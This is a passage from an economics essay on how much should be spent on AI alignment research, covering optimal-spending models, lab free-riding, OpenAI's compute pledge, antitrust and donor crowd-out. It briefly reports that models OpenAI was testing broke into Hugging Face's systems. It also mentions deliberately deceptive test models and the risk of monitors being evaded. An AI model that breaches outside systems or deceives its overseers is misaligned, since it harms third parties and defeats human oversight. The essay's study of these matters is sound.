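If each of 340 million Americans counted only their own benefit, Jones's rough 1.8 percent would fall from about $1,000 a year per person to three ten-thousandths of a cent. In the full model, it would be exactly zero, because the first dollar returns almost nothing to the person who pays it. The same formula therefore gives a large sum for society but no voluntary spending, whatever one thinks of the inputs.

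*Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025) looks at what governments have spent on defence against asteroids. Its generous estimate for the United States is $3 billion. If this halved the risk, it lowered each American's chance of dying in an impact over ten years by about 12 in a million. That is roughly $0.75 million per expected American life saved, a tenth of Jones's $7.5 million. Europe spends about half as much per person, and other countries spend very little.

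Free-riding between countries can't explain all of the shortfall. It would lead the United States to ignore foreign lives, but Chevalier already excludes them and still finds that spending is a tenth of the expected amount. Chevalier suggests that voters may struggle to judge tiny probabilities, or may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths. Growiec and Prettner (2025) propose in *The Paradox of Doom* that people who expect extinction become more impatient and so invest less in preventing it. If these explanations are right, spending would remain below Jones's benchmark even if every country paid its share.

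### From mitigation to alignment research

It is hard to derive a research budget from Jones's total, because the total covers more than research. A country could spend 1 percent of GDP on mitigation in Jones's sense without hiring another alignment researcher. Jones compares AI with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP to limit a mortality risk of around 0.3 percent. Most of that was output lost because people stayed at home. The counterpart in AI might be slower development, and Jones's slides list slowing down and sticking to narrow medical systems alongside safety research. DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a reprinted New York Times article, adds lawyers and diplomats to negotiate treaties.

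Lashkari doubts that mitigation can be separated from AI development, because most proposals for reducing the risk also change how companies build AI or how fast they build it. Lashkari puts all AI investment in the United States at about 1 percent of GDP, so Jones's lower figure would have meant spending about as much on making AI safe as on building it. Spending on climate change, by Lashkari's estimate, is 0.6 to 1.2 percent of GDP.

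*The Economics of p(doom)* gives even larger numbers. It estimates that society should be willing to give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year, forever, to escape a 1 percent chance of immediate extinction and a further 1 percent chance 50 years later. For a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction, the figure is 87.5 percent of consumption if AI would otherwise make the economy grow by 30 percent a year. These figures assume the danger is removed completely, so they set a ceiling on what a perfect solution would be worth. They don't support the paper's conclusion that investment in alignment research is far too low, because the calculation leaves out how much risk a given amount of spending would remove, and money spent on research that fails would be wasted.

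Other proposals would devote a share of the industry's own resources to safety. OpenAI promised in 2023 to spend 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then on aligning superintelligent AI, and Gan calculates what different shares would achieve. In Gan's main scenario, moving computing power from customers to safety research, with more moved early on, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. Such shares are easier to turn into rules than a percentage of GDP, but the result again depends on an assumption about how productive safety research is.

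### Is AI safety underfunded a thousandfold?

Impatient_Longtermist used Jones's paper to argue that the United States alone should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times as much on AI safety as the whole world did in 2024. The calculation divides proposed US spending of $290 billion to $1.5 trillion a year by global spending of just over $100 million. The upper figure is about 5 percent of US GDP, although the post describes it as 8 percent. DT Next, which makes a similar comparison, attributes the $100 million estimate to Stephen McAleese, a software engineer who added up grants from databases.

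The ratio of optimal to current spending relies on an outdated figure for current spending. Donors may give $1.85 billion in 2026, and 1 percent of US GDP is about 170 times that. The estimate of optimal spending is even less certain. When every year's cost is counted, it is zero if the risk is 1 percent, but about $2.6 trillion a year, or 1,400 times what donors may give, if the risk is 5 percent. A ratio that changes this much with one disputed input is a poor guide to funding. Jones is more careful, telling Gilson (2026) only that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

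A large optimal total is also weak evidence about what the next dollar would achieve. The table uses the same curve as Jones's model and assumes a 1 percent risk, half of which can be removed. It counts only American lives, valued at $10 million each, and varies how much the first $1 billion achieves.

| First $1 billion lowers the risk by | Value of the first dollar | Best spending per year for ten years |
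|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | $0.34 | None |
| 1 in 1 million | $3.40 | $612 billion |
| 1 in 100,000 | $34 | $176 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $340 | $29 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | $3,400 | $4 billion |

Jones's baseline is close to the top row. The bottom row matches the earlier illustration of a billionaire donor, and its optimal total is small because the research soon removes all the risk it can. If donors gave $1.85 billion this year, spending would be nearly half the optimum, yet another dollar would still be worth more than $2,000. If the first $1 billion lowered the risk by only 1 in a million, the field would be underfunded by a factor of more than 300, and another dollar would be worth $3.40.

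The curve also assumes that money turns into research at a steady rate. Experienced researchers and grantmakers are scarce, so the best ten-year plan may start with low spending even if the total is large. A commenter replying to Impatient_Longtermist asked how much risk reduction each dollar was assumed to buy, and feared that a sudden $100 billion a year could do more harm than good. In slides, Jones calls spending that amount straightforward to justify. Both could be right if Jones means that spending should eventually reach that level and the commenter is objecting to reaching it next year.

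For funders, the value of the next dollar matters more than the optimal total, and it may be easier to judge. *When you don't know the optimal answer, the marginal answer* makes this point about public policy, where people can often tell that a city needs more crime prevention without knowing the ideal amount. Another reply to Impatient_Longtermist compared alignment with global health, where the best charities save a life for about $5,000. Alignment research would match that if $1 billion lowered the risk of extinction by 1 in 40,000, counting only people alive today. At Jones's baseline, alignment research would cost over $1 million per life saved.

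### What to measure

It would be most useful to know how much a given amount of research spending lowers the risk, and how quickly that effect fades as spending grows. Plausible values of a life differ by a factor of three in Jones's simulations, and the survey medians are five to ten times Jones's baseline risk, but the rows of the last table differ by a factor of 10,000, and nobody has good evidence for choosing among them. Better evidence would also help regulators. In Gan's companion paper *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a regulator that wants to guarantee a limit on risk has to plan for the lowest research productivity it can't rule out, so evidence that raises this lower bound makes the guarantee cheaper.

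Because nobody can run a randomised trial with extinction as the outcome, *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* recommends estimating intermediate results. For alignment, researchers could train models with hidden faults, such as a habit of deceiving their overseers, and give comparable teams $1 million, $10 million or $100 million to develop ways of finding them. If the best-funded teams found many more faults, that would be evidence that more money still buys progress at that scale. If all the teams did about equally well, large spending totals would be hard to defend for this kind of research. Someone would still have to judge how much a higher detection rate lowers the chance of catastrophe, which depends on whether labs act on the results.

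## Do AI labs free-ride on each other?

Relying on rivals' work is only one reason a lab might spend too little on alignment research. A lab whose managers doubt the danger is real would spend little even if it had no rivals.

### Signs of free-riding

A free-riding lab would put little money into research its rivals can copy. It would spend more on work it can keep to itself, such as adjusting its own model. But a lab that saw little danger would make the same choice, and so would one that could earn more by using its chips to serve customers.

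Secrecy is a less direct sign that a lab takes spillovers seriously. Hiding its best methods stops others from free-riding on them, but the lab may also have security reasons, because a description of how a monitor catches a misbehaving model could help someone evade the monitor.

Small payments into joint funds would also be consistent with free-riding, since each member gains from the others' payments whether or not it pays. But members may pay little because they think their own researchers would use the money better. OpenAI argues that labs like itself are in "a unique position" to do alignment research that needs the most advanced models and a lot of computing power.

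A lab's reaction to its rivals' spending would be better evidence than any of these. In the five-lab example, each lab spends 2.17. If one stopped, the other four would each raise their spending to 2.70, replacing 97 percent of the loss. A lab that doubted the danger would not react. One that funded alignment to win customers might cut its spending, because it would have one fewer competitor to match.

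### How much research spills over between firms

Most evidence on spillovers comes from ordinary commercial research. Spillovers are hard to measure because a competitor's research affects a firm in two opposite ways. The firm can learn from the research, but it may also lose customers to the competitor's better product.

Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated the two effects by using the fact that firms with similar technology don't always have the same customers. They measured how close firms were in technology by comparing their patents, and how close they were in the market by comparing their sales. Technological closeness is 1 if two firms spread their patents across technical fields in the same proportions, and 0 if they have no field in common. A firm with all its patents in speech recognition and a firm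 with half there and half in chip design would score 0.71. For each firm *i*, the economists then added up the research of all other firms *j*, weighted by closeness:

research pool of firm *i* = Σ closeness(*i*, *j*) × accumulated research spending of firm *j*.

They did this once with technological closeness, to capture learning, and once with market closeness, to capture rivalry.

A boom in a technology could raise every firm's research and profits at once, which would look like a spillover. Bloom and colleagues therefore used changes in federal and state tax incentives, which make research cheaper for some firms for reasons unrelated to the technology's prospects. They found that the learning effect is larger than the rivalry effect, and that research returns at least twice as much to society as to the firm that pays for it.

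Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018), in *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, extended the analysis to 1,985 firms and data up to 2015. They estimated the return on additional research at 57.7 percent for society and 13.6 percent for the firm doing it. A firm that could earn 14 percent elsewhere would therefore turn down research that returns about four times as much to society as to the firm.

Rivalry, by contrast, encourages research, because a firm profits from taking its competitors' sales even though this doesn't benefit society. Lucking and colleagues found that a firm's stock market value falls when its market rivals do more research. If this effect were larger than the learning effect, firms might do too much research overall.

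AI labs use similar technology and sell similar products to the same customers, so spillovers and rivalry should both be strong. For alignment, rivalry should matter more for improvements that customers notice, and spillovers more for research on deception. The estimates are based on firms' market value, patents, productivity and research spending, so they leave out any benefit from preventing a catastrophe.

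These studies are good evidence that research benefits other firms, but much weaker evidence that firms respond by cutting back their own. In Lucking and colleagues' data, a 10 percent increase in research by a firm's market rivals was associated with a 5.4 percent rise in the firm's own research, relative to its sales. The same increase by firms with similar technology was associated with a 12.5 percent rise. A promising discovery could lead all of them to spend more, so the figures don't prove that firms react to one another's budgets. But if firms do free-ride on commercial research, other factors usually outweigh the effect.

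### What labs disclose

Repeating this analysis for alignment would require several years of spending figures from each lab, and labs don't publish them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) does not give alignment's share of staff or computing power, though it gives many other numbers about the company's research. By mid-August, for example, the company's median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI agents a day at customer prices, and agents did 3.1 workdays for every human workday.

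However, OpenAI can evidently sort at least some of its computing power by purpose. It reports that from July 20 to August 6, most of the computing power in one group of training experiments went to runs meant to test safety and security improvements. These experiments involved Astra-class models, OpenAI's most advanced at the time.

The same report shows how strongly projects compete for chips. In August OpenAI restricted work on Astra because of early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Computing power for Astra-class training fell by 59 percent in a week, and training of other models took up about 85 percent of the freed capacity.

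Securities filings describe a lab's legal duties more clearly than its safety budget. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests against those of people its conduct affects and the responsible development of AI. That duty lets directors pay for safety at investors' expense, but it doesn't set an amount. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down how much Anthropic would willingly pay for safety, perhaps because it wants to look like a normal company. By the same account, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, so a lack of cash would not explain a small alignment budget, although the company has also committed roughly $800 billion to future computing power.

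Outside estimates can't fill the gap. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* covers the total computing power of five leading developers, but combines what they use for research, training and running finished models. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* counts publications, but notes that its figures for Google DeepMind come from an index of papers and those for OpenAI and Anthropic come from company blogs, so the labs' shares of safety research aren't comparable.

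### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI created a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI systems smarter than people. It promised this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

That was a smaller commitment than it sounds. It covered only the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and it didn't specify how much the team would get each year. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reports that the team never learned whether to expect 20 percent each year, 5 percent each year, or 1 or 2 percent at first and most of the promised 20 percent in the fourth year. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, 5 percent of the 2023 amount would be about 0.6 percent of what the company had by the fourth year.

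About six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20 percent of even the 2023 amount. Executives routinely refused its requests for chips beyond its regular budget. The team published a paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. In May 2024 both leaders left and OpenAI disbanded the team, which then had about 25 members. A later *New Yorker* investigation, summarised in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, put the team's share at 1 to 2 percent. That could have fit the most lenient reading of the pledge if OpenAI had provided much more in the fourth year, but it disbanded the team in less than a year.

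A lab can underfund a public good without planning to rely on anyone else, if it ignores the benefit to others. Kahn's sources did not claim that OpenAI was counting on rivals to do the research, and Leike blamed a preference for "shiny products". Five of the sources thought the shortage had worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another thought it had existed from the start.

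In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code, and OpenAI then expanded its monitoring. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the monitoring adds about a fifth to the computing power used to run the monitored models. OpenAI has not disclosed what share of its total computing power this represents, so outsiders cannot compare the figure with its 2023 pledge of 20 percent. The pledge was also for research, while this computing power runs a safeguard.

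The difference between the two cases fits the theory fairly well. Rivals can copy a published method but can't use OpenAI's monitoring of its own models, so OpenAI has more reason to pay for the monitoring. But the Hugging Face breach could explain the difference equally well, because it gave OpenAI an urgent problem that the Superalignment team never had.

### The labs' joint fund

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose current members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In October 2023 it set up a "$10 million+" AI Safety Fund to pay for independent research. Manifund reports that the fund distributed most of this money in 2024 and 2025 and last announced new grants in December 2025. The fund appears to be winding down, and the Forum plans to use the remaining money for narrow projects on urgent problems.

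Ten million dollars is about half a percent of what Manifund expects philanthropists to give to AI safety in 2026. Even if the six current members had provided all of it, each would have paid only about $1.7 million. If each company preferred to let the others pay, we would expect contributions this small relative to the companies' size.

Other reasons may explain why the fund wasn't renewed. The institute that ran it announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum had to take over. Labs have also joined other schemes, which they may have found more useful than a fund of their own. Several labs, including OpenAI, back Britain's Alignment Project. Google DeepMind joined with Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and two other funders to offer up to $10 million for research on the safety of interacting AI agents, as much as was originally planned for the Forum's whole fund.

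### What labs give away

Labs share some of their work without any joint fund. They have published methods such as learning from human feedback, which all their competitors now use in some form. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) points out that these tests were limited to models already available to the public. The members of the Frontier Model Forum have also agreed to share information about safety, but few details are public.

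Deeper cooperation may need outside money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has announced a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections between labs, aimed at security problems that arise before a model's release.

Companies also support outside researchers. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers credits for Tinker, the company's service for training models, to people studying the safety of models that anyone can download. The table adds three schemes from Manifund's bulletin. The last column is a guess at what each company may gain.

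| Company | Support for outside research | Possible private return |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, with four other funders | Up to $10 million in total | Results it can use for its own agents |
| Thinking Machines | Up to $50,000 in credits per grant | Researchers who know its product |
| Mercor, which provides experts for AI training | $5 million | Researchers who know its platform |
| NVIDIA | Computing power valued at $250 million over five years | Future demand for its chips |

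Credits and computing power probably cost these companies less than their stated value. Mercor also excludes start-ups that sell AI training data, so it will not fund its own competitors.

NVIDIA, which supplies the labs, has made by far the largest commitment. It can sell chips to whichever lab wins, so it benefits if alignment research makes customers more willing to use AI from any of them. A single lab would lose some of that benefit to its rivals. A common supplier therefore has a stronger reason than any one lab to fund research that everyone can use.

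However, we can't tell much about free-riding from how openly labs share their results. Once a lab has paid for a study, publishing it costs little, may attract good researchers, and can protect the lab by making rivals' models safer. Free-riding affects how much research the lab does in the first place. In the five-lab example, every lab shares everything it finds, but together they do only about a fifth of the research that would be best for them as a group.

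### Antitrust law and joint research

Labs could reduce free-riding by agreeing to do research together, but American competition law may discourage them. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually treat an agreement between competitors to fix prices or limit output as illegal whatever its purpose. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

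Felstead expects most joint safety research to survive a legal challenge. Labs are unlikely to get into serious trouble for testing one another's models, sharing accident reports or building models together. The risk grows if they also exchange release dates or pricing plans, and it is greatest if they agree to hold products back. For example, if labs signed a contract to pause development whenever one of their models failed a test for dangerous abilities, a court might treat it as an illegal limit on output. Labs also couldn't agree to keep prices high to fund more safety research, because that would be price fixing.

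Both the government and private companies can sue, and even a weak lawsuit takes time and money to fight. In 2024, Anthropic asked regulators to explain what kinds of safety cooperation the law allows. That December, the government withdrew its general guidelines on collaboration between competitors.

Congress could build on the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, one of several remedies Felstead reviews. The Act requires courts to judge joint research contracts by the rule of reason, and partners who notify the government can limit any damages to the actual loss rather than triple that amount. Much joint alignment research would probably qualify already, but an agreement to pause would need a new exception.

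Another possible template is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies exchange information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for companies that share information or help one another to reduce the risks of the most advanced AI models.

Regulators could act without Congress by issuing new guidelines listing the kinds of safety research they would not challenge. The old guidelines protected collaborations with no more than 20 percent of a market, and joint research that had at least three independent competitors. Felstead doubts that limits like these would help the leading labs. New guidelines also couldn't prevent private lawsuits. In the meantime, labs can describe a planned project to the Department of Justice and ask how it would respond.

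Antitrust law is a better explanation for the lack of agreements to slow down than for low spending on research. Paying into a research fund doesn't limit anyone's output, and the Forum ran one for two years. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models after the government had withdrawn its guidelines. No competition rule stops a lab from spending more on its own alignment team.

### How far the record fits

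The labs' behaviour fits the idea that they undervalue benefits to others. OpenAI broke a promise to fund research that would have helped everyone, and the labs' industry body set up only a very small joint fund. It is much less clear that the labs free-ride on each other, meaning that one spends less because its rivals spend more.

The closest evidence of that kind is about speed. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic is willing to host outside evaluators on its own, but would accept other measures to slow AI development only if the whole industry did. A company that thinks this way would contribute to a public good if the others had to contribute too. But Anthropic would lose customers by slowing down alone, and might not lose any by doing more alignment research alone, so its attitude to research budgets may be different.

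If labs do too little alignment research because they rely on one another to do it, an agreement among them could fix the problem. But if they do too little because they ignore the benefit to the public, the shortfall would remain after such an agreement, since even a single company that owned all the labs would ignore that benefit.

To find out whether labs free-ride, researchers would need each lab's annual spending on alignment, in money, staff and computing power. The figures should separate work on current products from research on deception and future systems, and an auditor should check that labs apply the same definitions. Otherwise a lab could make its alignment budget look larger by relabelling ordinary product work. One year of data would not be enough, because a low budget could result from free-riding, doubt about the danger or a lack of good projects.

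With several years of data, researchers could look for times when one lab's spending changed for internal reasons and see how its rivals responded. The end of OpenAI's Superalignment team in May 2024 would be a good case. If other labs then expanded similar research, they had probably been relying on OpenAI to do some of it, though researchers would have to allow for staff who took their projects to new employers. If the other labs cut back, competition had probably been driving their spending. If they changed nothing, free-riding is unlikely to be the main reason labs spend so little.

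## Do gifts displace government and company money?

Like labs, donors have to guess how others will react to their spending. Suppose a philanthropist gives $10 million to alignment research, and a government that would have funded some of the same work spends $6 million less. Total funding rises by only $4 million. Economists call the $6 million reduction crowd-out. If a gift instead leads others to spend more, they call it crowd-in. The simplest model of public goods predicts almost complete crowd-out. Most field studies find much less, and some find crowd-in.

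### The neutrality theorem

In the five-lab example, each lab gives 2.17 and the total is 10.9. If a government taxes each lab 1 and spends the 5 it collects on the same research, each lab cuts its own gift by 1, to 1.17. Each lab keeps as much for itself as before, and the total stays at 10.9.

Warr (1983), in *The Private Provision of a Public Good*, proved that this happens whatever the contributors' tastes. In the example, a lab stops giving when the amount it keeps is nine times the total, *G*. Adding up what the five labs keep and what goes to research gives

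5 × 9*G* + *G* = 500,

so *G* is 10.9. The only sum of money in the equation is the labs' combined 500, so it makes no difference which lab holds it or whether some of it passes through the tax office. Warr's general proof takes the same step. Each contributor's private spending depends only on prices and on the total amount of the public good, so the budgets add up to one equation that contains everyone's combined income and nobody's individual income.

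Bergstrom, Blume and Varian showed in *On the private provision of public goods* that the result holds only for changes small enough that the same people keep contributing. A tax of 5 on each lab would take more than the 2.17 it was giving, so the labs would stop giving and the total would rise to 25. Taxing people who give nothing can also raise the total, since they have no gift to cut. Warr adds that the proof doesn't carry over directly to people who each pay for several public goods, as many philanthropists do.

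*Income Redistribution and Public Good Provision* tested the theorem in the laboratory by unexpectedly moving money between members of a group. The group's total contribution stayed the same, as Warr predicted, although individuals adjusted their gifts by less than the theorem implied.

### A gift from outside

Unlike a tax on the labs, a philanthropist's gift brings in new money, but in this model it barely raises total research. If a donor gives 5, the 500 in the equation becomes 505, but the labs cut their own research by 4.89. The total therefore rises by only 0.11, and crowd-out is 98 percent. Giving the labs 5 in cash would have the same result. A government grant paid for by taxpayers who fund no alignment research would do no better.

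Crowd-out is much smaller if labs profit from their own research. Suppose each lab also gains 0.05 ln(own alignment research), as in the earlier example of joint products. A gift of 5 then raises the total by 3.8, from 36.1 to 39.9, and crowd-out falls to 24 percent. The donor's research can replace the public benefit of a lab's work, but it can't win the lab customers, so the lab keeps most of its own programme.

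The size of the gift matters too.

| Outside gift | Total if labs gain nothing extra from their own research | Total if they do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.9 | 36.1 |
| 5 | 11.0 | 39.9 |
| 20 | 20.0 | 52.4 |
| 50 | 50.0 | 80.0 |

Labs can't withdraw more than they were spending, so crowd-out offsets a smaller share of a large gift. In the middle column, the labs stop giving once the donor's gift reaches 11.1, and each further dollar raises the total by a full dollar. A donor who wants a total of 50 must therefore give all 50, although 39 would be enough if the labs did not react. In the right-hand column, a gift of 50 displaces only 6.

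Crowd-out is also incomplete when donors enjoy the act of giving or care about different things. *Differentiated Public Goods* (Chung, 2024) models citizens who each prefer some public goods to others, and finds that government money doesn't replace private money dollar for dollar. Alignment research is varied enough for this to matter. For example, a lab that needs a monitor for its own agents won't cancel that project because a foundation has funded mathematical theory.

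### When governments pay, do donors give less?

Grants and gifts often rise together because they have a common cause. After a hurricane, for example, both the government and the public give more to the Red Cross. A simple comparison of the two would suggest that grants attract gifts, even if each grant discouraged some giving.

Andreoni and Payne (2011), in *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?*, tried to remove this bias. They used the tax returns of 8,062 American charities, mostly in social services, from 1985 to 2002. A simple comparison showed no crowd-out. They then used only the changes in grants linked to the seniority of a state's members of Congress, which affects how much public money charities receive but gives donors no obvious reason to change their gifts. On this measure, a $1,000 grant reduced private gifts by $757. The estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error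 from roughly $180 to $1,340.

Donations fell mainly because the charities did less fundraising; the donors themselves hardly reacted to the grants. After a $1,000 grant, a charity spent $141 less on fundraising. Each dollar of fundraising had been bringing in $5.64, so this cut accounts for almost $800 in lost donations. Apart from this effect, donors gave about $40 more. Counting what they saved on fundraising, charities were still about $385 better off for each $1,000 of grants. If this is the mechanism, a funder could avoid most of the loss by requiring charities to keep up their fundraising.

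*Crowding Out and Crowding In of Private Donations and Government Grants* (Heutel, 2014) used similar tax returns for almost 30,000 charities and found crowd-in, with each extra dollar of grants raising gifts by 10 to 30 cents, though most of the estimates fell just short of statistical significance. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Heutel held fundraising constant and the result should therefore be compared with Andreoni and Payne's $40 increase. Both suggest that donors don't give less in response to government grants. Crowd-in was stronger for young charities and disappeared for the oldest. Donors may find a grant reassuring when they don't know the organisation, but learn little from a grant to one they have supported for decades.

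Andreoni (2019), in *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?*, describes two more studies. Among more than 13,000 Canadian charities, crowd-out was close to 100 percent. Much of it came from reduced fundraising, including fewer events, while people who gave directly gave more. In Britain, Andreoni, Payne and Smith followed more than 5,000 applications for large National Lottery grants between 2002 and 2005. A panel had scored every application, so they could compare winners with charities that scored about as well but got nothing. Winning raised a charity's total income and seemed to attract other money, especially for charities with incomes below £1 million, and the effect outlasted the year of the award. This is the most convincing of these designs because the comparison indicates fairly directly what would have happened to the winners without a grant.

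*Government support and charitable donations* (De Wit and Bekkers, 2017) combined the results of earlier studies. About two-thirds of the estimates showed crowd-out, where private gifts fall as government support rises, and one-third showed crowd-in, where they rise with it. In experiments, private gifts fell by an average of 64 cents for each extra dollar from the government. In nonexperimental data, they rose by 6 cents.

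The gap probably has more than one cause. Field data may hide some crowd-out, for the reason the hurricane illustrates. Experiments may exaggerate it, because participants know exactly how much the government has given and ordinary donors seldom do. A study reviewed in IZA World of Labor's *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?* supports the second explanation. When American states began using lottery revenue for education, private gifts to education fell by 8 percent, partly because some states advertised the revenue heavily.

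The main funders of alignment research are much better informed than ordinary donors. Manifund counts 43 people on Coefficient Giving's AI grant teams, and part of their job is to know what others are funding. These funders may therefore behave more like the people in the experiments than like the donors in the field data. But if Coefficient stops funding a research group because a government is now paying for it, Coefficient can give the money to another group. A study of individual charities would count this as crowd-out, even though the field as a whole had lost no funding.

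### When donors pay, do governments spend less?

There is less evidence about whether gifts displace government money. Heutel also tested this and found no effect of private donations on government grants. This result is only weakly reassuring, because the test could have missed a real effect. Heutel used charities' income from membership dues to isolate changes in donations, but dues turned out to predict donations poorly.

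The evidence on health aid is more extensive and more disputed. In *Public financing of health in developing countries*, Lu, Schneider and colleagues (2010) studied what governments did with their own money when foreign donors paid for health care. For every dollar of aid, governments moved between 43 cents and $1.14 of their own funds to other priorities, Medical Xpress (2010) reported. But governments' own health spending appears to have risen where nongovernmental organisations received most of the aid.

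In May 2012 Rajaie Batniji and Eran Bendavid of Stanford argued that outliers and questionable data had strongly influenced this finding, but they withdrew their essay the following month. According to their *Retraction* (2012), they had reported the wrong analysis, which did not allow for lasting differences between countries. When they ran the intended analysis, they found an effect similar in size and significance to the original.

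That error removed one criticism, but *Public financing, external assistance and household health payments* notes that another group, Ooms and colleagues, also contested the finding. In a 2013 exchange, Murray, Dieleman and colleagues still considered the evidence of displacement compelling but wanted more data and better methods (*More Data and Appropriate Statistical Methods Needed*). Two of them had worked on the original study. *Measuring the displacement and replacement of government health expenditure* (Dieleman and Hanlon, 2013) described the research up to then as contradictory. More recently, *Aid, debt, International Monetary Fund conditionalities and domestic health financing* found that aid passing through government budgets does displace some domestic health spending. Some displacement therefore seems likely. If each dollar of aid displaces 43 cents, more than half of the aid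 adds to health spending, but if it displaces $1.14, health spending falls.

Health aid is only loosely comparable to alignment funding. A health ministry that receives aid already has a large budget that its government can cut. Most governments have spent little or nothing on alignment, and a gift can't displace more than a government would otherwise have spent, so the risk is mainly that gifts will reduce future budgets. The health studies also suggest that the recipient matters. A gift to a government's own research fund lets the treasury reduce its contribution directly, while a gift to an independent group does not.

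### Research grants that attract other money

Scientific research is closer to alignment research than health care or social services are, and most of the evidence there suggests that money from one source attracts money from others. In "Measuring the Effect of Federal Research Funding on Private Donations at Research Universities" (2001), Abigail Payne found that an extra dollar of federal research money raised private donations to American research universities by about 65 cents.

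Lauren Lanahan, Alexandra Graddy-Reed and Maryann Feldman studied university research budgets field by field in "The Domino Effects of Federal Research Funding" (2016). When federal funding for a field at a university rose by 10 percent, funding from companies rose by 4.7 percent, from nonprofits by 4.1 percent, and from state and local governments by 2.2 percent.

A grant can attract other grants by paying for equipment and staff that make the next project cheaper, by producing early results that a cautious funder wants to see, or by showing that expert reviewers thought well of the team. But a discovery that makes a field look promising will also attract every kind of funder at once, and it is hard to rule this out completely as the reason grants arrive together.

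Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen dealt with the problem more convincingly in "The Intellectual Spoils of War?", a study of companies' research in rich countries. They used changes in military research budgets, which often depend more on wars and politics than on an industry's commercial prospects. A 10 percent increase in government-funded research led companies in the same industry to increase their own research spending by about 5 percent. This is the best reason to doubt that labs would respond to outside funding by cutting their own alignment work. But much of that public money went to the companies themselves. Alignment grants mostly go to universities and nonprofits, and a lab might treat them as a reason to do less.

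All three studies examine the effects of government money. They don't show whether a philanthropist's gift brings in government money, or whether the additional funds would otherwise have gone to other fields.

### Would governments have paid for alignment?

The worry that philanthropy lets governments stay out begins with how officials set budgets. A minister with £20 million to spare could put it into hospitals or alignment research. If donors have already promised to fund the research, the hospitals have the stronger claim. Nobody has to cancel anything, so this kind of crowd-out leaves no trace in the accounts. (Well-funded research might also prevent the failures that would have pushed governments to act.)

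Donors can also displace government research by hiring away its staff. Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution, was previously chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute. If the institute can't find an equally good replacement, some of Coefficient's $160 million will have moved expertise out of government rather than adding to the total, even if the official budget stays the same. The same applies to researchers who leave labs for donor-funded nonprofits.

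People who think philanthropy attracts government money reply that there was no field to fund until donors built one. A government programme needs researchers who can write good proposals and reviewers who can recognise them. In 2023, Britain put £100 million into an AI taskforce, which later became the AI Security Institute. The taskforce's early partners included ARC Evals, which tested models for dangerous abilities, and the Center for AI Safety. Philanthropists had funded both. Without such groups, the taskforce would have had to start more slowly or rely more heavily on the labs. Early grants may also show later funders that work in a new field is respectable, as Heutel found they do for young charities.

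But Britain acted within months of ChatGPT's success, when AI had become an urgent political issue, so it would probably have spent the money anyway. Philanthropy may have had more effect on what the money could buy than on whether the government spent it.

The second account fits the past better, because governments spent so little that donors had almost nothing to displace. The first will become more plausible as governments start budgeting for alignment and donors offer to pay for the same projects.

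### Britain's Alignment Project

The Alignment Project is the best place to look for both effects, since governments, companies and charities all fund it. The UK's AI Security Institute launched it in July 2025 with over £15 million, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The first backers included two British public research funders, the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. By early 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft, Australia's AI Safety Institute and several philanthropic funders had added £12 million, bringing the total to £27 million.

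If the newcomers had completely displaced the first backers, the total would have stayed near £15 million, so there is no sign of crowd-out within this fund and this round. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the company's £5.6 million, almost half of the new money, increased the number of already vetted projects that the fund could support in the current round. That is plausible, because the institute had received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60.

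Crowd-out could still happen elsewhere. The British government might put less into the next round because companies have shown that they will pay. Schmidt Sciences might otherwise have spent its share on its own alignment programmes, and OpenAI might have spent its £5.6 million on internal research. OpenAI presents the research it funds as different from the work it does itself, and says that outsiders are often at least as well placed to do conceptual and theoretical research. If so, its grant displaced little of its own work. But a lab that can count on outsiders to do theory also has less reason to hire theorists.

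The Canadian contribution shows how hard it is to identify new money. Brooks (2026) reports in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* that CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, committed $1 million to the Alignment Project. Four Canadian teams will receive $165,000 each for a year, with a possible second year. The money comes through the research programme that CIFAR runs for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which supports 12 other projects. The Alignment Project crowded money in if it persuaded Canada to enlarge that programme, but if the four grants came out of a fixed budget, Canada may have moved the money from other safety research to alignment.

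### American programmes
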